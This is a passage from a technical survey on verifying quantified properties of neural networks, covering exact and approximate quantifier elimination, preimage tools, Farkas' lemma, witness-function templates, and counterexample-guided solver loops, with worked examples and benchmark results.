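Ren and colleagues tried exact elimination on one of the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The network has five inputs, 300 hidden neurons in six layers, and five outputs, each of which is the score for one possible advisory. The advisory with the lowest score is selected. They used Redlog, a computer algebra package that implements virtual substitution and a version of cylindrical algebraic decomposition.

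The idea came from their earlier work on systems built from components. If each component has a contract, then eliminating all the internal variables from the combined contracts gives the strongest property that the whole system is guaranteed to have. For a network, the neurons are the components and the strongest property of an output is its exact range. The full encoding was too much for Redlog, so Ren and colleagues worked through the network layer by layer:

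1. Compute the exact range of every weighted sum in the first hidden layer.
2. If a sum is never negative, replace the neuron by its linear formula. If it is never positive, replace the neuron by zero.
3. Compute the ranges in the next layer from the simplified encoding of everything before it, and simplify that layer too.
4. Continue until the output layer.

The encoding has to keep the unstable neurons of earlier layers, because their ranges alone don't capture how their values are related. For example, two neurons that both compute ReLU(s) for s in [−1, 1] each have the range [0, 1]. Their difference is always 0, but the two ranges only imply that it lies in [−1, 1].

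Small input regions leave most neurons stable, so the pruning in step 2 removes most of the case splits. Redlog could compute the exact range of a neuron with six to eight unstable neurons before it within a few tens of seconds. One more unstable neuron could push the time above 1,000 seconds or cause a timeout. When too many unstable neurons remained, Ren and colleagues could replace some of them with their ranges, which gives an over-approximation.

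They tested whether the advisory "clear of conflict" stays the same when every normalised input may change by up to δ. The tests used five sample points, ten threads and a limit of 7,200 seconds.

| δ | Exact ranges finished | Time when finished | Robustness proved with approximate ranges | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4 of 5 points | 21–112 s | 5 of 5 points | 16–26 s |
| 0.01 | 1 of 5 | 75 s | 4 of 5 | 24–65 s |
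| 0.025 | none | – | 1 of 5 | 49–542 s |

One run that timed out at δ = 0.01 finished after 16,216 seconds when given more time. The same point had taken 75 seconds at half the radius.

Approximate ranges proved robustness in every case that exact ranges did, and in five more, so exact elimination brought no benefit for these yes-or-no questions. Even exact ranges can be inconclusive, because comparing the outputs' ranges separately ignores how the outputs vary together. For example, if x is in [0,1] and two outputs are x and x + 0.1, their ranges overlap although the first output is always lower. Ren and colleagues suggest adding the comparison between outputs to the formula before elimination.

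### Deriving the largest safe perturbation

Exact elimination did offer something that a satisfiability solver does not. Suppose an output may change by at most ε around a reference input x₀. The condition on the perturbation size δ is

for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ → |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ ε,

where δ is a free variable. Reluplex and the interval-based verifier ReluVal approach the largest permitted δ by repeated halving. Eliminating "for all x" gives this limit in one step, just as elimination gave the largest range of disturbances for the small network.

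For one sample point and δ = 0.01, the exact range showed that the "clear of conflict" score could change by at most 0.00000651. Ren and colleagues then asked for the largest δ that keeps the change within 0.000003. Redlog returned δ ≤ 0.00460093247 in 4.5 seconds. That time excludes the forward pass through the layers, which took 75 seconds for this point and radius in the robustness tests.

The forward pass is necessary because the derivation uses the pruned network. Pruning is correct only for inputs within the radius δ₀ of that pass, here 0.01, so the derived limit is valid only if it is at most δ₀. If the forward pass is exact and ε is smaller than the change it computes, this condition holds automatically, because a radius of δ₀ allows too large a change. If the forward pass over-approximates, the limit must be checked against δ₀.

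In the small network, eliminating variables after pruning can overstate the limit on δ. At x = 0.5 and u = 1, the weighted sum is −0.5 and the output is 0. If both inputs may move by up to δ₀ = 0.2, the sum stays below zero, so pruning replaces the neuron with the constant 0. Suppose a loose forward pass bounds the output change by 0.15, and an engineer asks for the largest δ that keeps the change within ε = 0.1. The pruned network's output never changes, so elimination puts no limit on δ. But the real sum can reach −0.5 + 2δ, so the true limit is 0.3. The calculation still proves that 0.2 is safe, because the pruned and real networks agree up to that radius.

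### The speed comparison with Reluplex

Ren and colleagues also tested whether the "clear of conflict" score stays at or below 1,500 over a much larger input region. They split the region into 32 boxes by halving the range of each of the five inputs, and used approximate ranges. The score stayed between about −522 and 1,453, so the property holds for the network they tested. Each box took 82 seconds on average.

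From this they assume a total of 2,624 seconds for all 45 networks, against more than 443,560 seconds for Reluplex and 14,603 seconds for ReluVal. But 2,624 seconds is the time for one network, with its 32 boxes processed one after another at 82 seconds each. All 45 networks would take 118,080 seconds (about 33 hours), roughly a quarter of the Reluplex figure but eight times the ReluVal figure. They also assume enough hardware to process all 32 boxes of a network in parallel, in which case the total would be 45 × 82 = 3,690 seconds. At ten threads per box, this would take 320 threads, and their machine had 40 logical cores.

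Both estimates also assume that the other 44 networks behave like the one tested. Even from the correct total, we could infer little about exact elimination, because the proof relied on over-approximation and input splitting, much as ReluVal does.

### Fairness as the volume of a projection

A different use of elimination appeared two years earlier. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, presented FairSquare, a tool that checks whether a decision program treats two groups alike on average. The program can be a neural network or another classifier, and a second program describes the population as a set of probability distributions. One fairness criterion for hiring is

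Pr(hired | minority) / Pr(hired | not minority) > 1 − ε.

No single applicant can violate this condition, so FairSquare has to measure how likely each outcome is. It encodes both programs as one formula φ and existentially quantifies every variable that is not drawn from a distribution, such as an intermediate result. Projecting these variables out leaves a region whose points are the random draws that lead to a given outcome, such as a minority applicant being hired. The probability of that outcome is the region's volume, weighted by the probability density at each point.

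The volume of an irregular region is hard to compute, so FairSquare searches for boxes inside the region, whose volumes are easy to compute. The search condition has alternating quantifiers: there exists a box such that for all points in it, φ holds. Eliminating the "for all" leaves a condition on the corners of the box, and an SMT solver can find corners that satisfy it. FairSquare used Z3 for solving and Redlog for elimination.

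For f, let the good region be where the output is at most 1. A box with x from x₁ to x₂ and u from u₁ to u₂ lies inside it exactly when x₂ − u₁ ≤ 1, because the largest x and the smallest u give the largest output. Suppose x is uniformly distributed over [0, 2] and u over [0, 1]. The box with x in [0, 1] and u in [0, 1] and the box with x in [1, 1.5] and u in [0.5, 1] both lie in the good region. Together they cover 62.5% of the rectangle, so the probability of a good output is at least 62.5%. The box with x in [1.5, 2] and u in [0, 0.5] lies in the bad region (apart from one corner, which has no area), so the probability is at most 87.5%. The exact value is 75%, and more boxes bring the two bounds closer to it. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), which describes an earlier version of the method, notes that the boxes can also serve as a certificate, since anyone can check that they lie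 in the right region and add up their volumes.

In Albarghouthi and colleagues' main example, a program hires applicants who attended one of the five top-ranked colleges or have enough years of experience relative to their college's rank. The program never reads an applicant's ethnicity, but minority applicants in the population model attend colleges ranked five places lower, and FairSquare found the hiring ratio was below 0.9. After the experience term was multiplied by five, FairSquare proved the ratio was above 0.9.

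Later methods gave up part of this certainty for speed or detail. VeriFair, the tool in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), draws random samples and has a very small chance of giving a wrong answer, whereas FairSquare never answers incorrectly. FairSquare only decides whether the ratio passes a chosen threshold, while *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023) estimates the probabilities themselves. The sampling library it uses, Volesti, does not directly provide statistical guarantees on the relative error.

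### Which approximation proves and which refutes

Let D be the range of x, and call x good if some permitted u satisfies the requirement. The property "for all x in D there exists u" holds exactly when every x in D is good. An inner approximation of the set of good values contains only good values but may miss some, while an outer approximation contains all of them and possibly some bad ones. For properties of the form "there exists x in D such that for all u", x is good if every permitted u satisfies the requirement.

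| Property | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
|---|---|---|
| for all x in D there exists u | proves it if it covers D | refutes it if it misses a point of D |
| there exists x in D such that for all u | proves it if it contains a point of D | refutes it if it contains no point of D |

In every other case the property stays undecided. For example, an inner approximation of x ≤ 1.8 and an outer approximation of x ≤ 2.4 neither prove nor refute the correction property for disturbances in [0,2]. For disturbances in [0,3], the same outer approximation refutes the property, because every x in (2.4,3] is a counterexample.

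Projecting an approximation of the preimage onto x approximates the set of x for which some u puts (x, u) in the preimage. The projection of a subset of the preimage contains only such x, and the projection of a superset contains all of them.

Both kinds of approximation can come from replacing the ReLU with straight lines. If the sum s lies between l and h, with l negative and h positive, the output z is at least 0, at least s, and at most h(s − l)/(h − l). These limits form the smallest triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. The upper line is itself a product of elimination. Mixed-integer solvers encode a ReLU with a switch d that is 0 or 1 and the constraints

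z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ h·d, z ≤ s − l(1 − d).

Gokavarapu proves that letting d take any value between 0 and 1 and then eliminating it gives exactly this triangle.

In the worked example, s lies in [−1, 2], so the upper line gives z ≤ (2/3)(s + 1). This line is at or below 1 when s ≤ 0.5. The true output is never above the line, so every pair with x − u ≤ 0.5 is good. Projecting out u gives the inner approximation x ≤ 1.5, which is too small to prove the property on [0,2].

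Splitting the range of x at 1 is enough to prove the property on all of [0,2]. For x in [0,1], s lies in [−1, 1] and the upper line never exceeds 1, so every pair is good. For x in [1,2], s is never negative, so the neuron is always active, and the exact condition x − u ≤ 1 gives x ≤ 2.

An outer approximation uses a lower line. Since z is at least s, every good pair satisfies x − u ≤ 1, so every good x is at most 2. This refutes the property for disturbances in [0,3]. The lower line z ≥ 0 is also correct but useless, because it allows every pair.

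### Preimage approximation tools

Tools for larger networks work on the same principle. PREMAP repeatedly splits the input region and uses linear bounds on the network to determine which parts lie inside or outside the preimage. Within each part, it optimises the bounds so that the approximation captures as much of the preimage as possible. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) describes PREMAP and presents an improved version, PREMAP2.

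An earlier tool, INVPROP, computes only outer approximations, so it could refute a property of the form "for all x there exists u" but never prove one. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), which introduced the tool, reports that in higher dimensions the method works best if the approximation is a box and would handle shapes such as spheres poorly. It also reports that refining the bounds of all hidden layers takes time quadratic in the network's depth, whereas ordinary forward bounds take linear time. A user can reduce this time by refining only the layers close to the output.

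*PREMAP* (2024) compares both tools with an exact method that computes the whole preimage. On average, PREMAP needed 69.2% fewer polytopes (bounded polyhedra) than the exact method on a vehicle-parking network, and 88.5% fewer for inner and 99.2% fewer for outer approximations on networks for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft. INVPROP was faster and tighter on the parking task, but the paper describes its scalability to deeper networks as a limitation.

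PREMAP stops when its approximation reaches a chosen coverage, which is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the exact preimage. It reached the targets of 0.90 for inner and 1.10 for outer approximations on all nine collision-avoidance networks. These approximations are good for estimating how often a network behaves well, but coverage is a poor predictor of whether an approximation will decide an alternating property.

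In the worked example, the good pairs cover an area of 1.5. The inner approximation x − u ≤ 0.9 has an area of 1.4, so it covers 93% of them, but its shadow ends at x = 1.9, so it doesn't prove the property on [0,2]. The triangle with corners (0,0), (0,1) and (2,1) covers only 67% of the good pairs, but it does prove the property because its shadow is all of [0,2]. To prove an alternating property, a tool would do better to look for at least one good u for every x than to fill the preimage evenly.

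### Approximation for any order of quantifiers

Preimage tools leave the quantifiers for a later step, whereas *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems* (Goubault and Putot, 2023) includes them in the approximation from the start. Its method accepts any number of quantifier alternations and computes both an inner and an outer approximation of the values a function can be made to reach.

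It starts from linear functions, where the answer has a simple formula. Take x in [1,2] and u in [0,1], so that the neuron in f is always active and f(x, u) = x − u. The requirement that for every x some u brings the output into [0,1] is equivalent to

for all x there exist u and t in [0,1] with x − u − t = 0.

With every variable at the middle of its range, the expression x − u − t equals 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Each variable can move it by at most 0.5 in either direction. The two existential variables can together move it by 1, but offsetting x takes up 0.5 of that. The values reachable for every x are therefore 0.5 ± 0.5, or [0, 1]. This interval contains 0, so the requirement holds.

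In general, existential variables widen the interval and universal ones narrow it. If the existential variables quantified after a universal variable cannot offset its influence, the set is empty.

For non-linear functions, the method bounds how much each variable can affect the result, usually by bounding the function's derivative with respect to that variable. An inner approximation assumes the largest possible effect for universal variables and the smallest for existential ones, and an outer approximation assumes the opposite.

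Goubault and Putot compared this method with exact elimination in Mathematica, using a simple model of a vehicle with a disturbance along the x-axis. They wanted the positions for which some starting state and steering input ensure that, for every disturbance, the vehicle is there at some time. For the x-coordinate, Mathematica took about 25 seconds and returned the interval [−0.1, 0.595]. The new method took 0.32 seconds and showed that the answer contains [−0.095, 0.590] and lies within [−0.1, 0.605]. Mathematica timed out on the problem with both coordinates and the heading together.

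| Benchmark | Variables | Alternations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| random linear function | 200 | 100 | 0.91 s |
| random linear function | 2,000 | 1,000 | 28.25 s |
| vehicle motion, 10 steps | 24 | 11 | 1.06 s |
| vehicle motion, 50 steps | 104 | 51 | 148.68 s |

The result is exact on the linear functions. The method handles a thousand alternations in under half a minute because it only has to add up influences on one linear function, with one interval per variable. This does not contradict the hardness results for linear arithmetic, which depend on formulas that combine many comparisons with "and" and "or". Results can be much looser for non-linear functions. On one small example with three variables, the inner approximation was a third as wide as the sampling estimate, and the outer approximation was more than twice as wide as that estimate.

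Inner approximations lose further precision when a function has several outputs. The value of u that suits one output may not suit another, so separate inner approximations cannot simply be combined. Goubault and Putot assign each existential variable to one output and treat it as universal for all the others. This is sound but pessimistic. For a linear example with two outputs, the method guaranteed the region [−1, 5] × [−3, 1], while the outer approximation was [−3, 7] × [−7, 5].

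### Splitting the range of x

The 2023 method computes which outputs are reachable. Checking an alternating network property involves the inverse problem of finding the values of x for which the requirement holds. *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot, 2026) solves this problem approximately by dividing the range of x into boxes. For each box, the tool tries to prove that the requirement holds for every x in it, and then that it holds for none. If both attempts fail, the tool halves the box and tries again on each half, stopping at a minimum width. The boxes proved to meet the requirement form an inner approximation of the set of solutions, and adding the undecided boxes gives an outer approximation.

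For the second test, the tool treats x as existential. If x is in [2.5, 3] in the previous example, the value of x − u − t at the midpoints is 2.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.75. All three variables can now vary freely, so they can change this value by up to 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 in either direction. The reachable interval [0.5, 3] does not contain 0, so no disturbance in this box has a suitable correction.

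The tool can also split the ranges of the quantified variables. Testing the parts of an existential variable's range separately never proves a false property, but it can fail to prove a true one, because different values of x may need different parts, as with the corrections 0 and 1 earlier. For inner approximations, Goubault and colleagues replace each part of an existential variable's range with its midpoint. This leaves only universal quantifiers, whose ranges can be split without loss. For outer approximations, they use midpoints for the universal variables instead.

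Splitting made a large difference in a robot arm problem. The tool had to find all points in a square that stay at least 0.5 away from the moving hand throughout the time interval [0, 2]. With a minimum box width of 0.1, it left 93% of the square undecided without splitting the interval and 9.2% with the midpoint method, but the running time rose from 0.165 to 5.3 seconds. Reducing the minimum width to 0.01 left 0.8% undecided and took 291 seconds.

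None of the benchmarks in the two papers is a neural network. The basic theorem of the 2026 paper also requires a continuously differentiable function, and ReLU has a kink at zero. Networks with tanh or sigmoid activations meet this requirement, but the theorem is useful for them only if the bounds on their derivatives are tight enough. For a ReLU network, the theorem applies to any box in which no neuron changes state, because the network is linear there. For a single output, the quantified set is then exact. A verifier could split the input region until no neuron changes state in most boxes, but boxes that contain a kink would need separate treatment, for example with the linear bounds that preimage tools use.

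The number of boxes also limits how many components x can have. The examples have at most three free variables. One example, with two free variables, is to find the points that avoid a collision with an object moving in a circle. Reducing the minimum width from 0.1 to 0.01 increased its running time from 25 to 3,100 seconds. Splitting the inputs this finely is feasible for a controller that reads a few sensor values, but not for a network that reads images.

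## Replacing elimination with witness functions and counterexample loops

Eliminating u, exactly or approximately, describes all the values of x that have a suitable u. To prove a property of the form "for all x there exists u", a verifier needs only one suitable u for each x in the range. An engineer may already know a rule for choosing u, and if not, solvers can search for one.

### Supplying a witness function

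The correction property of the small network f(x, u) = ReLU(x − u) is that for all x in [0,2] there exists u in [0,1] with f(x, u) ≤ 1. A witness function π, which logicians call a Skolem function, gives a correction π(x) for every disturbance x. Replacing u by π(x) leaves a property with a single quantifier block:

for all x in [0,2]: 0 ≤ π(x) ≤ 1 ∧ f(x, π(x)) ≤ 1.

One candidate, mentioned earlier, is π(x) = ReLU(x − 1). To check it, the verifier searches for a violation:

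0 ≤ x ≤ 2 ∧ u = ReLU(x − 1) ∧ (u < 0 ∨ u > 1 ∨ f(x, u) > 1).

If x is at most 1, then u = 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x lies between 1 and 2, then u = x − 1, which is in [0,1], and the output is 1. The query is UNSAT, so the property holds.

The query stays within linear arithmetic because π is a small ReLU network. A trained controller can replace π, since VNN-LIB 2.0 allows several networks in one query and an equation can connect the controller's output to the input u.

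If a witness function fails, the property may still be true. With π(x) = x/4, the solver returns x = 2, where the correction 0.5 leaves 1.5 but the correction 1 works. Confirming that a counterexample is real therefore requires a second query with x fixed, as before.

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* reports such a false alarm for a drone avoiding a tree trunk. The barrier function b was a network with 32 neurons. The solver dReal checked b together with one controller and rejected the pair because, in one state, that controller would make b fall at a rate of 1.30. With no steering input, b would have risen at a rate of 0.0095, so the fault in that state was in the controller and not the barrier function.

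Every true "for all, there exists" property has a witness function, but the function may have to jump. An earlier example was

h(p, q) = max( min(½ − p, 1 − q), min(p − ½, q) ),

with the property that for all p in [0,1] some q in [0,1] gives h(p, q) ≤ 0. For p below ½ only q = 1 works, and for p above ½ only q = 0 does. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so no ReLU network can be a witness here, however well someone trains it. A list of candidates gets around the jump. The property "for all p, h(p, 0) ≤ 0 or h(p, 1) ≤ 0" is true and has one quantifier block, at the price of a second copy of h.

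A condition on u can also replace the function. Software verification uses this idea to prove that every run of one program has a matching run of another when the programs make arbitrary choices. *Forall-Exists Relational Verification by Filtering to Forall-Forall* (Nagasamudram, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) lets the user write a condition that picks out suitable choices, and the verifier proves the property for all choices that meet it. This alone would be unsound, because a condition that no choice meets would make every property provable. The method therefore also checks that at least one choice meets the condition.

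For the correction property, a suitable condition is u ≥ x − 1. The verifier proves that f(x, u) ≤ 1 for all x in [0,2] and all u in [0,1] that satisfy this condition, which is an ordinary query about the network. The added check is that for every x in [0,2], there exists some u in [0,1] with u ≥ x − 1. This check still has the form "for all, there exists", but it doesn't involve the network, and Fourier–Motzkin elimination reduces it to x ≤ 2 in one step.

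### Farkas' lemma

A witness function removes "there exists". Farkas' lemma, published in 1902, removes "for all" when the variables range over a polyhedron and the requirement is linear. Let Mv ≤ r be a list of linear inequalities in the variables v that has at least one solution. The lemma states that

every v with Mv ≤ r satisfies aᵀv ≤ d

if and only if

there exist multipliers y ≥ 0 with yᵀM = aᵀ and yᵀr ≤ d.

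Multiplying each row of Mv ≤ r by its multiplier and adding the results gives aᵀv ≤ yᵀr, which implies aᵀv ≤ d. Any inequality derived this way clearly follows from the system, so the substance of the lemma is the converse, that every linear consequence of the system has such a derivation.

A second version covers contradictory systems. The system Mv ≤ r has no solution exactly when some y ≥ 0 satisfies yᵀM = 0 and yᵀr < 0. Multiplying each row by its entry in y and adding the results gives 0 ≤ yᵀr, which is false because yᵀr is negative. PICID's proofs of UNSAT answers, described earlier, consist of such multipliers.

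Take the question of which disturbances x have no suitable correction. Since ReLU(x − u) ≤ 1 means the same as x − u ≤ 1, a correction must satisfy

−u ≤ 1 − x, u ≤ 1, −u ≤ 0.

No u satisfies all of these exactly when there are multipliers y₁, y₂, y₃ ≥ 0 with

−y₁ + y₂ − y₃ = 0 and (1 − x)y₁ + y₂ < 0.

The choice y₁ = y₂ = 1, y₃ = 0 turns the last inequality into x > 2, and no other choice permits a smaller x. The statement "there exists x in [0,2] such that every u in [0,1] fails" has therefore become a search for x and three multipliers, all existentially quantified. Because x is at most 2, this search has no solution, so the property holds.

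The new query contains the product of x and y₁, so it is no longer linear. Listing all the essentially different choices of multipliers would avoid the product, since each choice gives a linear condition on x. This amounts to computing the projection, as Fourier–Motzkin elimination does, and the list can be exponentially long. Leaving the multipliers as unknowns keeps the formula short, but the solver then has to handle products.

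The lemma also applies only to a single polyhedron. If u passes through unstable neurons, each activation pattern has its own list of inequalities. A value of u is bad only if it fails under the pattern it produces, so showing that x is a counterexample requires multipliers for every pattern that some u can produce.

### Searching for a witness with a template

When nobody knows a response, a solver can look for one of a fixed shape. Chatterjee and colleagues do this in a tool called QuantiSAT. It replaces each "there exists" variable by a polynomial in the preceding "for all" variables, with unknown coefficients and a maximum degree D that the user chooses. For the correction property with D = 1, this template is u = p + qx. The task is then to find p and q such that for all x in [0,2]

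p + qx ≥ 0, p + qx ≤ 1, x − (p + qx) ≤ 1.

Each of these must follow from −x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 2, so Farkas' lemma applies. The last one, rewritten as (1 − q)x ≤ 1 + p, holds on the whole interval exactly when there are y₁, y₂ ≥ 0 with

y₁ − y₂ = 1 − q and 2y₁ ≤ 1 + p,

where y₁ belongs to x ≤ 2 and y₂ to −x ≤ 0. The other two inequalities get multipliers of their own. Everything unknown now stands under "there exists", and a solver may return p = 0, q = ½, y₁ = ½ and y₂ = 0. This is the correction u = x/2. The constant u = 1 is another solution, but ReLU(x − 1) is not, because it has a bend.

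The final system is linear in this example, but in general it contains products of template coefficients and multipliers, because the template can also occur among the premises. QuantiSAT passes the quantifier-free result to Z3 and MathSAT. For formulas that are already non-linear, it replaces Farkas' lemma with related theorems about polynomials.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the method is sound, meaning that its answers are always correct, and semi-complete, meaning that it finds a witness whenever one of degree at most D exists. For a fixed template degree, it runs in subexponential time and polynomial space. If it finds no witness, it returns "unknown", and the user can run it again on the negated formula.

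The second run has a good chance of succeeding when a property of the form "for all x there exists u" is false. The negation begins with "there exists x", and no "for all" precedes that x, so its witness is a constant and a template of degree 0 is enough. A true property can be harder. For example, the property for h has no polynomial witness of any degree.

QuantiSAT's tests used degrees 0, 1 and 2, with a ten-minute limit per formula. The table shows how many formulas each tool found a witness for.

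| Benchmarks | Formulas | QuantiSAT | Z3, any witness | Z3, same templates | cvc5, same templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keymaera, linear | 222 | 222 | 202 | 222 | 210 |
| Mjollnir, linear | 3,600 | 877 | 476 | 593 | 397 |
| Keymaera, non-linear | 511 | 503 | 481 | 483 | 481 |
| PolySynth, non-linear | 32 | 30 | 20 | 28 | 6 |

The tools differ most clearly on the Mjollnir set, though QuantiSAT solved less than a quarter of its formulas. QuantiSAT was the only tool to solve 157 of them. Z3, when free to use any function, was the only tool to solve another 76, which according to Chatterjee and colleagues need complicated witnesses, such as functions with many pieces. Because the goal was to obtain witnesses, Z3 and cvc5 received formulas in which a function or a template had already replaced each "there exists" variable. The results therefore don't measure how the two solvers perform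 on the original quantified formulas.

None of the benchmark sets consists of neural networks, and the method would have difficulty with them. If the neurons are existentially quantified along with u, each neuron also needs a polynomial template. The correction u = 1 then fails, because the neuron computes ReLU(x − 1), which is not a polynomial on [0,2]. The correction u = x/2 still works, because x − u is never negative there and the neuron's output is x/2. In general, this version can only find responses under which no neuron changes state.

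If the neurons are universally quantified instead, they need no template. The extra quantifier block causes no problem here because the template for u removes the only existential quantifier. But the method requires implications between linear inequalities, and k unstable neurons can produce 2^k of them, one for each activation pattern. Chatterjee and colleagues name piecewise linear templates as future work. These would suit ReLU networks better because they could express responses such as ReLU(x − 1).

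### Duality for control barrier functions

In a control barrier function, the network b takes only the state x as input. The control input u enters the system's dynamics, ẋ = F(x) + G(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. So u never passes through a neuron, and for a fixed state all the conditions on u are linear, which is where Farkas' lemma works best.

Inside one activation region, b is a linear function of x with some slope vector w. A state on the boundary b(x) = 0 is safe if some u with Au ≤ c keeps b from falling:

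wᵀ(F(x) + G(x)u) ≥ 0.

A counterexample is a boundary state for which every permitted u violates this. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* uses Farkas' lemma to replace "every permitted u" by the existence of a number y₀ ≥ 0 and a vector y ≥ 0 with

yᵀA = y₀wᵀG(x) and y₀wᵀF(x) + yᵀc < 0.

The verifier then searches for x, y₀ and y together. No quantifier alternation is left, but the search is usually a non-linear program because F and G are often non-linear functions of x. A linear program is enough in some special cases, such as when u is unrestricted, F is linear and G is constant.

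Checking only the inside of each linear region can miss a fault at a kink. The paper gives the example b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, where x₁ changes at rate x₁ + u and x₂ at rate −x₁ + 5x₂, and u may be any number. Away from the kinks, a suitable u can move x₁ in the direction that increases b. But at the corner x = (0, 1), x₂ grows at rate 5 whatever u is, and the system leaves the set where b ≥ 0.

At such a point, the verifier must consider all the regions that meet there. The state is safe if, for at least one of these regions, some u moves the system into or along it without lowering b. Otherwise, the state is a counterexample. The query then contains one set of multipliers for each region and a single shared x.

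The largest test was a spacecraft rendezvous problem with six state variables and a network of three 32-neuron layers. It took 13,906 seconds, of which 12,108 were spent listing 207,405 activation patterns along the boundary and 1,798 checking them. Most of the time therefore went to enumerating activation patterns, a usual difficulty with ReLU networks, rather than to handling the quantifier over u. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the related barrier certificates and an algorithm that can verify or refute a certificate.

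### Two solvers in a loop

A verifier can also build up the response from examples. It keeps a list of responses, empty at first, and repeats these steps:

1. *Challenge:* search for an x in the range for which no response on the list works. If there is none, the property is true.
2. *Response:* fix this x and search for a suitable u. If there is none, the property is false and x is a counterexample.
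3. Add u to the list and return to step 1.

Both searches are ordinary satisfiability queries. For the correction property, suppose the first challenge is x = 1.5 and the response is u = 1. The next challenge query is 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 ∧ f(x, 1) > 1, which is unsatisfiable, so the property holds.

The loop runs forever if each response is instead the smallest correction that works and the next challenge is always halfway between the largest disturbance covered so far and 2.

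| Round | Challenge x | Response u | Disturbances not yet covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 1.5 < x ≤ 2 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3/4 | 1.75 < x ≤ 2 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 7/8 | 1.875 < x ≤ 2 |

Every response in the table is correct, but no finite number of them covers x = 2. The same sequence can occur when x ranges over [0,3], where the property is false, if the challenges never go above 2. Each round also adds a copy of the network to the challenge query, so the queries become harder while the loop makes less and less progress.

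*Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (Correnson, Nießen and colleagues, 2024) divides the work in a similar way to find bugs in programs. It uses two symbolic execution engines, which run a program on unknowns instead of concrete inputs. One looks for a run, and the other encodes the claim that no second run matches it. In one example, a voting program should treat candidates A and B alike, so every run should have a counterpart with the two counts exchanged. However, a vote for B mistakenly sets B's count to A's count plus one. Two votes for B therefore give the counts (A, B) = (0, 1). The other possible pairs of votes give (2, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 1), so no run ends with the exchanged counts (1, 0). Testing only some of the possible counterparts could not have established this bug, because an untested one might have matched.

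### Returning a term instead of a number

The loop fails to terminate because a numerical response such as 3/4 hides the reason it works. Model-based projection recovers that reason. Given a requirement R(x, u) and values x*, u* that satisfy it, it returns a condition on x alone that

- is true at x*,
- guarantees, wherever it is true, that some u satisfies R, and
- comes from a finite set of conditions fixed by R.

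For linear arithmetic, model-based projection can use the test points of virtual substitution. It tries only the lower bound on u that is largest at the challenge x*, whereas full elimination tries them all. In the correction property, the lower bounds on u are 0 and x − 1. At x* = 1.5 these equal 0 and 0.5, so the response is the term x − 1. Substituting it for u turns 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 into 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, and x − u ≤ 1 into 1 ≤ 1, which always holds. This one response therefore covers every disturbance x from 1 to 2.

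The next challenge must lie below 1, for example at x* = 0.4, where the larger lower bound is 0. The response u = 0 covers every x up to 1, so no challenge remains. Because there are only two lower bounds to choose from, the loop needs at most two responses. Together they give "use x − 1 if x is at least 1, and 0 otherwise", which is the witness function ReLU(x − 1) from the start of this section.

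For a larger network, the values x* and u* also determine which neurons are active. Model-based projection can fix those states, which reduces the requirement to a list of linear inequalities, and then project only that list. Each round therefore handles one activation pattern instead of the 2^k cases of a full elimination. The loop may still have to visit exponentially many patterns, but it stops as soon as the conditions found so far cover the range of x.

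Alternatively, the verifier can substitute the term into the whole network and add f(x, x − 1) to the challenge query. This covers all activation patterns at once, including those in which x − 1 works for a different reason. However, it adds another copy of the network to the query, whereas a projected condition adds no neurons.

### Loops inside general-purpose solvers

Z3, cvc5 and Yices accept quantified linear arithmetic directly and run loops of this kind internally. Z3 treats the formula as a game, an approach that Chatterjee and colleagues attribute to Bjørner and Janota, among others. One player chooses values for the "there exists" variables to make the formula true, and the other chooses values for the "for all" variables to make it false. When a player has no move left, model-based projection turns the opponent's winning moves into a general condition. The losing player then avoids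 every position where those moves would win, not just the one it tried.

cvc5 works by instantiation. It looks for values that violate a "for all" statement, finds the tightest bound at those values, and adds a copy of the statement with that bound's term in place of the variable. Chatterjee and colleagues describe quantifier instantiation as incomplete, which is true of it in general. In linear real arithmetic with one alternation, however, the finitely many bounds are enough to reach an answer. Yices has a loop for "there exists, for all" formulas, and its extension YicesQS supports any number of alternations. It also generalises each answer from a single point to a region.

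Results from SMT-COMP, the annual competition of SMT solvers, give some idea of how well this works. In 2024, quantified linear real arithmetic shared a division with integer and non-linear problems. SMT-COMP's *Arith (Single Query Track)* (2024) lists 1,666 benchmarks, 1,013 of them in linear real arithmetic, with a limit of 20 minutes each. cvc5 solved 1,472 and YicesQS 1,408, but these totals do not separate the linear real problems from the rest. YicesQS ranked first on satisfiable formulas and on answers within 24 seconds. The ranking may also depend on the theory. In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the LIA logic in the Single Query Track* (2025), which covers quantified linear integer arithmetic, Z3-alpha came first with 234 of 300 benchmarks solved, ahead of cvc5 with 223.

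Older results show how much these solvers gain from methods designed for arithmetic. According to SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the LRA division*, CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, solved 263 of 282 quantified linear real arithmetic benchmarks in 2016, and Z3 solved 246. Vampire, a theorem prover for general first-order logic, solved 12. But counterexample loops are not always faster than elimination. For one benchmark with 12 quantifiers, SMT-LIB lists 391 seconds for CVC4 and 0.19 seconds for the elimination tool Redlog.

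These counts are weak evidence about networks, whose formulas have few quantifier blocks but many case splits. Z3 and CVC4 failed even on the simple quantifier-free queries in Katz and colleagues' tests, and a loop inside such a solver requires answering many queries of that kind. Building the loop around a network verifier therefore seems more promising, since the verifier only has to return satisfying values or UNSAT. If the responses are numerical, the verifier needs no changes, but the loop may not terminate unless x or u has finitely many values.

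### Monotone parameters and bisection

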